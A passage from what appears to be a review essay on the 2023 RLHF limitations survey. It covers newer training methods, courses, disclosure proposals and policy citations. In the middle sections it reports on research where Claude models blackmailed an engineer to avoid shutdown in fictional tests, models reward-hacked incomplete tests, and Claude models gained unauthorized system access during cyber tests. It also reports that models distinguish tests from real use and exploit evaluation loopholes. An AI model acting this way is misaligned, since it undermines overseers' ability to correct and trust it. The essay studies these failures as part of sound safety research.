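This is simpler, but in theory it gives the same result. In the earlier example, where 73% of evaluators preferred one answer, a weak KL penalty would again let the policy give that answer almost every time. Lang and colleagues point out that their results also apply here, because evaluators who see only part of the work make the same misleading comparisons.

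AI feedback replaces many human judgements with those of another model, which usually follows written principles. It costs less than human feedback, and a model can read in full a long log that a person would skim. But people still have to choose the principles, and the policy can learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is a small test of whether reward hacking persists with such rewards. No person judged the programs during training, but the model still learned to pass two simple tests without getting better at the task. It did get better when the researchers rewarded it for passing the full set of tests. So reward hacking can occur without a human judge if the automatic check is incomplete. The evidence is partial, because the researchers chose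 the two tests to imitate human evaluators, and a developer would normally use more.

The table compares the three methods on the survey's fundamental limitations.

| Limitation | Direct preference optimization | AI feedback | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge hard tasks badly | Keeps | Reduces if the judging model is more reliable | Remove where a complete check exists |
| People can be misled | Keeps | Reduces, but the judging model can be misled | Remove where a complete check exists |
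| Good data is expensive | Keeps | Reduces | Reduce, though good checks cost money |
| Richer feedback takes more effort | Keeps | Reduces | Keep; many checks give only a pass or fail |
| Rewards capture one person's values poorly, and a society's worse | Keeps | Keeps | Keep; the checks do not measure values |
| Reward models misgeneralize | Removes the reward model, but the policy can misgeneralize from the same data | Keeps | Remove the reward model |
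| Imperfect rewards lead to reward hacking | Reduces; there is no reward model to exploit, but the comparisons are still flawed | Keeps | Keep wherever the check is incomplete |
| Policies fail in new situations | Keeps | Keeps | Keep |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Keeps in theory, since the ideal policy is the same | Keeps | Keep |

Verifiable rewards make the biggest difference, but only for tasks like mathematics and programming, because automated tests can't measure qualities such as the kindness of advice to a grieving user.

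### Misgeneralization in 2026

None of the three methods ensures that a model will behave well in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem in 2025. Their safety training was mostly RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use. When tested as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies. Their team included Samuel Marks, who had also worked on the survey. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, after an AI judge had removed any in which the model misbehaved. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this reward model was a poor measure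 of good behaviour in such situations.

Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth of that size, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, did equally well even though it looked nothing like the tests. A Claude model had rewritten each answer in this smaller set to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

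Training a model on imitations of the tests could also give false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of their methods would prevent reward hacking.

More serious failures became public that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit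 of a narrow task. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its models, but admitted that its pre-release audits had not alerted it to misalignment this severe. It also said that its work to reduce reward hacking was unfinished.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, when Kutasov's team found training that carried over to their tests, but only after trying several kinds that had much less effect.

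### How the 2023 labels hold up

Partial observability no longer looks as tractable as the survey suggested. The survey's remedy was to show evaluators everything the policy observes. That is feasible for a robot hand, but an agent may produce thousands of lines of logs, more than evaluators have time to read. Newer models also leave evaluators less reasoning to inspect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The problem is still tractable for short tasks, where evaluators have time to look at everything.

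The "tractable" label also looks optimistic for simple human mistakes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made mistakes more common among evaluators who were trying at least as hard as before. Developers can reduce such mistakes with more time and better checks, as Casper et al. argue, but Wen and colleagues did not test how much extra time would have been enough.

Data poisoning still looks tractable, since developers have an estimate of how much false feedback an attack needs and some defences that need few resources. Failures that researchers can measure well also look tractable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced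 researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they already had public benchmarks. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

Among the limitations the survey calls fundamental, misled evaluators and reward hacking have the best support. In Wen's experiment, evaluators were misled much less when the model was rewarded for actual correctness, which fits the survey's claim that a full solution has to stop relying on human approval. The case that disagreement in society is a fundamental limitation is more mixed. The proof that comparisons cannot always reveal average value applies when nobody records the context behind them. Developers can record who made each judgement and what instructions they were given, but they would still have to decide whose preferences count.

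The survey gave two labels to the misgeneralization of reward models, and the evidence does not show which is right. Researchers reported that the reward model Anthropic was using at the time failed in a setting unlike its training data, but a later model might do better.

Power-seeking has the weakest support as an explanation of what models have done. Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail to avoid a shutdown mainly to gaps in safety training, although such blackmail looks like the behaviour that Casper et al. expected reinforcement learning to encourage. The gaps let the model fall back on what it had learned from pretraining text, probably including science fiction about AI. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and further reinforcement learning improved its behaviour. The blackmail is therefore closer to the biases a policy inherits from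 its original model, a problem that Casper et al. called tractable.

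## How newcomers and policy audiences have used the paper

Casper and colleagues expected later work to make some of their technical claims outdated, but still urged policymakers and researchers to invest in the agenda. Both groups have used the survey mainly as a reference. AI safety courses list it as optional reading, and official reports cite it for the general point that human feedback has limits. There is much less evidence that anyone has taken up its specific proposals.

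### In courses

MIT AI Alignment, one of the two student groups that helped with the survey, runs an eight-week introductory reading group. Participants meet weekly in small sections and have no work between meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). The reading list for the session on RLHF (MIT's *Week 2*) has four core readings and five recommended ones, the last of which is the survey. The core readings include the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead evaluators.

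Even a group with some reason to favour the survey put a single experiment ahead of it. That seems sensible for beginners, because an experiment gives them one result to argue about, whereas the survey covers more than 250 papers.

Another course outline, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), gives the survey a similar place. Its week on RLHF has eight core readings, which take nearly two hours including discussion. The survey is the last of four further readings, and the outline recommends only sections 2 to 4, in 25 minutes. That allows about a minute for each of the 23 problems and no time for the remedies. The selection omits section 5, which contains the disclosure proposals, and the survey does not reappear in the week on policy, so students who follow the outline would know it as a purely technical paper.

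BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, has a unit on human and AI feedback, but it is hard to tell whether the unit uses the survey. BlueDot's audio episode *Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the survey's title without the word "Open". However, the episode's description is about Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback, and recommends reading that paper in full. Either the title or the description is presumably a mistake, so the episode is poor evidence that BlueDot recommended the survey.

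In BlueDot's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that each optional reading rarely had more than 20 readers. The true numbers may be higher, since some participants may not have marked optional readings as done. Those who did the readings may also have been the most engaged participants. These figures are for the whole course, and Jones does not discuss Casper et al.'s survey. But if other courses are similar, few newcomers will have come to the survey through a list of optional readings.

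BlueDot's participants struggled more with projects than with readings. Attendance fell from 74% in the last taught session to 54% in the first project session, and 36% of participants submitted a project. Facilitators often thought the suggested projects were too ambitious for newcomers, which made projects overrun and may have discouraged some participants. BlueDot planned to give the next group example projects and write-up templates. Casper and colleagues provide neither, and most of their 23 problems are far too broad for a beginner's project.

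There is no clear public evidence that a newcomer has chosen a project from the list. Several of the early follow-up studies came from the survey's own authors, who already knew the problems well.

BlueDot also found that discussions were more productive when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked only why a technique might not be safe enough. A class that reads only about the survey's problems is likely to have the less productive kind of discussion, so it would help to assign the matching remedies too. BlueDot's participants also liked researching a topic, explaining it to someone else and then discussing it as a group. The survey's short, separate entries would suit this exercise, with each student taking a different problem.

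### Later lists of open problems

Some of the survey's co-authors later wrote other lists that help readers more in choosing what to work on. Usman Anwar, one of these co-authors, led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. A research question is much closer to a project than a problem is, and readers of the 2023 survey have to pick such questions out of passing remarks.

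Casper also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which has the narrower subject of models whose weights anyone can download. It identifies 16 technical challenges in data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. It also extends the survey's case for disclosure by arguing that a science of open-model safety needs open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

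The most recent list is the furthest from the original format. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, with Casper as third author, follow the stages of a standard risk-management process: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. They also classify problems by what is holding up progress:

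- experts do not agree on the science or the technical methods;
- AI safety practice conflicts with established risk-management frameworks, or challenges them;
- experts agree on what to do, but organisations do not do it properly.

Sorting problems into these three kinds is more practical than dividing them into tractable and fundamental ones, because the first kind needs research, the second needs work on standards, and the third may need pressure from regulators or customers. Unlike the 2023 survey, Ziosi and colleagues' paper also names the people best placed to address the problems, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators, and has an online version that they maintain and can update.

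Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions in their newer list, preferring to leave those to the people closest to each problem, whereas the 2023 survey suggests remedies for each stage of RLHF. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe. The same caution applies to the 2023 survey. Only two of its 23 problems concern the joint training of the reward model and the policy, but that count is little evidence of how well researchers understand joint training.

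### What companies should disclose

The survey's main policy proposal is a list of 11 details that companies should disclose when they use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications. Casper and colleagues argue that disclosure would show how carefully a company checks its models and strengthen its incentives to reduce risks. Companies could privately give auditors the details that could help others build dangerous systems.

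| Group | What the company would disclose | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data | Biases that the model had before RLHF |
| Human feedback | How it selected and trained evaluators | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable evaluators |
| Human feedback | How it chose the examples, and its defences against poisoning if they came from a public product | Unrepresentative examples, too little adversarial training, or openings for an attack |
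| Human feedback | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings | Feedback that is too scarce or carries too little information |
| Human feedback | Its quality checks and how consistent evaluators were | Weak quality control |
| Reward model | The loss function and how it modelled disagreement | How far the reward model's assumptions are from real evaluators |
| Reward model | Results of evaluations, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | A reward model that favours the wrong outputs |
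| Policy | Results of evaluations, including red teaming and tests for risky capabilities such as deception | Problems in the finished model |
| System-wide safety | Internal and external audits and red teaming | Risks that the auditors identified |
| System-wide safety | Expected risks and likely failures | What the company knew could go wrong |
| System-wide safety | Plans to monitor the model and correct failures | Whether the company is ready for problems after release |

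When the authors announced the survey, a reader asked whether the case for transparency was any stronger for RLHF than for other safety techniques. One author agreed that the main advantages of transparency are not unique to RLHF, but said the survey lists some RLHF-specific details that companies should disclose.

By my count, this reply holds for six of the 11 items: the four about evaluators, examples, feedback types and quality checks, and the two about the reward model. The other five would apply to almost any AI model. Even the first "human feedback" item is about pretraining, which happens before anyone gives feedback.

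The six specific items are the more original part of the proposal, and an example in the survey shows their value. OpenAI had reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, about half were aged 25 to 34, and it selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear, but they could identify the selection of evaluators as a possible cause because OpenAI had published how it chose them.

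Later events exposed gaps in the list. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, disclosing the 11 items would have revealed that OpenAI was using users' ratings, but the items don't cover how a company balances several reward signals. The list also omits the share of the data each evaluator supplied, which affects whether one person could plant a backdoor. It predates the wide use of AI feedback, and an auditor would now want to know which model did the judging and what principles it followed.

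Pay is missing too. The survey reports that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work. It also warns that evaluators who earn a fixed amount per example have a reason to take less care with each one. Disclosing pay rates would therefore help outsiders judge both the quality of the feedback and the treatment of the workers.

Casper and colleagues did not specify how companies should document these items, and said that more specific policy prescriptions were beyond the paper's scope. A company could satisfy most of the items with a paragraph or with a hundred pages. The survey mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions in a 2023 investigation, but only after problems with ChatGPT had appeared. A regulator that wanted the answers in advance would first have to decide how much detail to require.

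### Citations in official reports

Official reports have used the survey's account of the problems more than its disclosure proposals. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, has at least three citations of the survey, each for a different claim:

- Current ways of training AI systems to pursue the intended goals have known limitations and may not work for highly advanced systems. The survey is the only source for this.
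- Developers do not understand the inner workings of their models, which makes it hard to change the models' behaviour and harder still to predict it. The survey is one of four sources.
- It is difficult to give an AI system an intended goal, and to check whether it has that goal. A note recommends the survey as further reading.

The first citation fits the survey well, since Casper and colleagues expect evaluators to struggle with systems more capable than they are. The second fits more loosely, because they call explaining a model's behaviour an unsolved problem only in a short passage about safety measures other than RLHF. The sentence after the first citation says that people's values vary widely. The UK government cites four other works for this, though it could also have cited the survey, which treats the variation as a fundamental limitation.

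These citations look independent, since none of the eight experts whom the government thanked for reviewing the discussion paper had worked on the survey. However, the discussion paper does not represent government policy, and it cites the survey only three times in more than 270 notes.

The governments at the summit also commissioned an international review of the evidence on AI safety. In the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) cite the survey twice when discussing alignment techniques. They cite it first as one of four sources on training models with human feedback, and then as the only source for the statement that people's attention, comprehension and trustworthiness are imperfect. That statement closely follows the survey's account of evaluators, who can be careless, unable to judge hard tasks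 well, or malicious.

Privitera and colleagues also conclude in the interim report that better feedback data is unlikely to be enough unless developers rethink how they train models. Casper et al. reach a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. Privitera and colleagues point out that the amount of human oversight in fine-tuning is tiny compared with the trillions of data points in pretraining, so it may fail to remove harmful knowledge the model has already picked up.

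Casper was one of the 16 members of the interim report's writing group, so the report's citations of the survey do not show that other experts independently found it useful. Casper also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so a citation there would have the same limitation as evidence.

The 2023 and 2024 reports together cite the survey five times, but never for its division of problems into tractable and fundamental or for its 11 disclosure items. Policymakers who came across the survey through these passages would have learned that human feedback is flawed, but not which flaws better methods could fix or what to ask companies about them.

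### Safety frameworks and legal duties

Companies have since begun to publish more about safety, though mostly on topics other than RLHF. According to Clare and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary at the start of 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some risk-management practices.

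A safety framework overlaps with the last group in the table, which covers expected risks and plans for dealing with failures. Even a thorough framework can omit who the evaluators were, how often they agreed and how the company tested its reward model. A legal duty to publish a framework or report serious incidents would therefore not cover the six RLHF-specific items. An audit requirement could, but only if the auditors may examine the training process as well as the finished model.

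Even if a law did require such details, its drafters might not have relied on the survey. Casper and colleagues were building on earlier proposals for independent audits and for regular reports on how developers design rewards. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a co-author of the survey, made one of those proposals in 2022.

The case for asking about training has become stronger since 2023. Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so pre-release tests can miss dangerous capabilities. The results of policy evaluations, one of the 11 items, are therefore less reassuring than they were then. Records of how a company chose its evaluators and checked their work do not depend on how the model behaves in a test.
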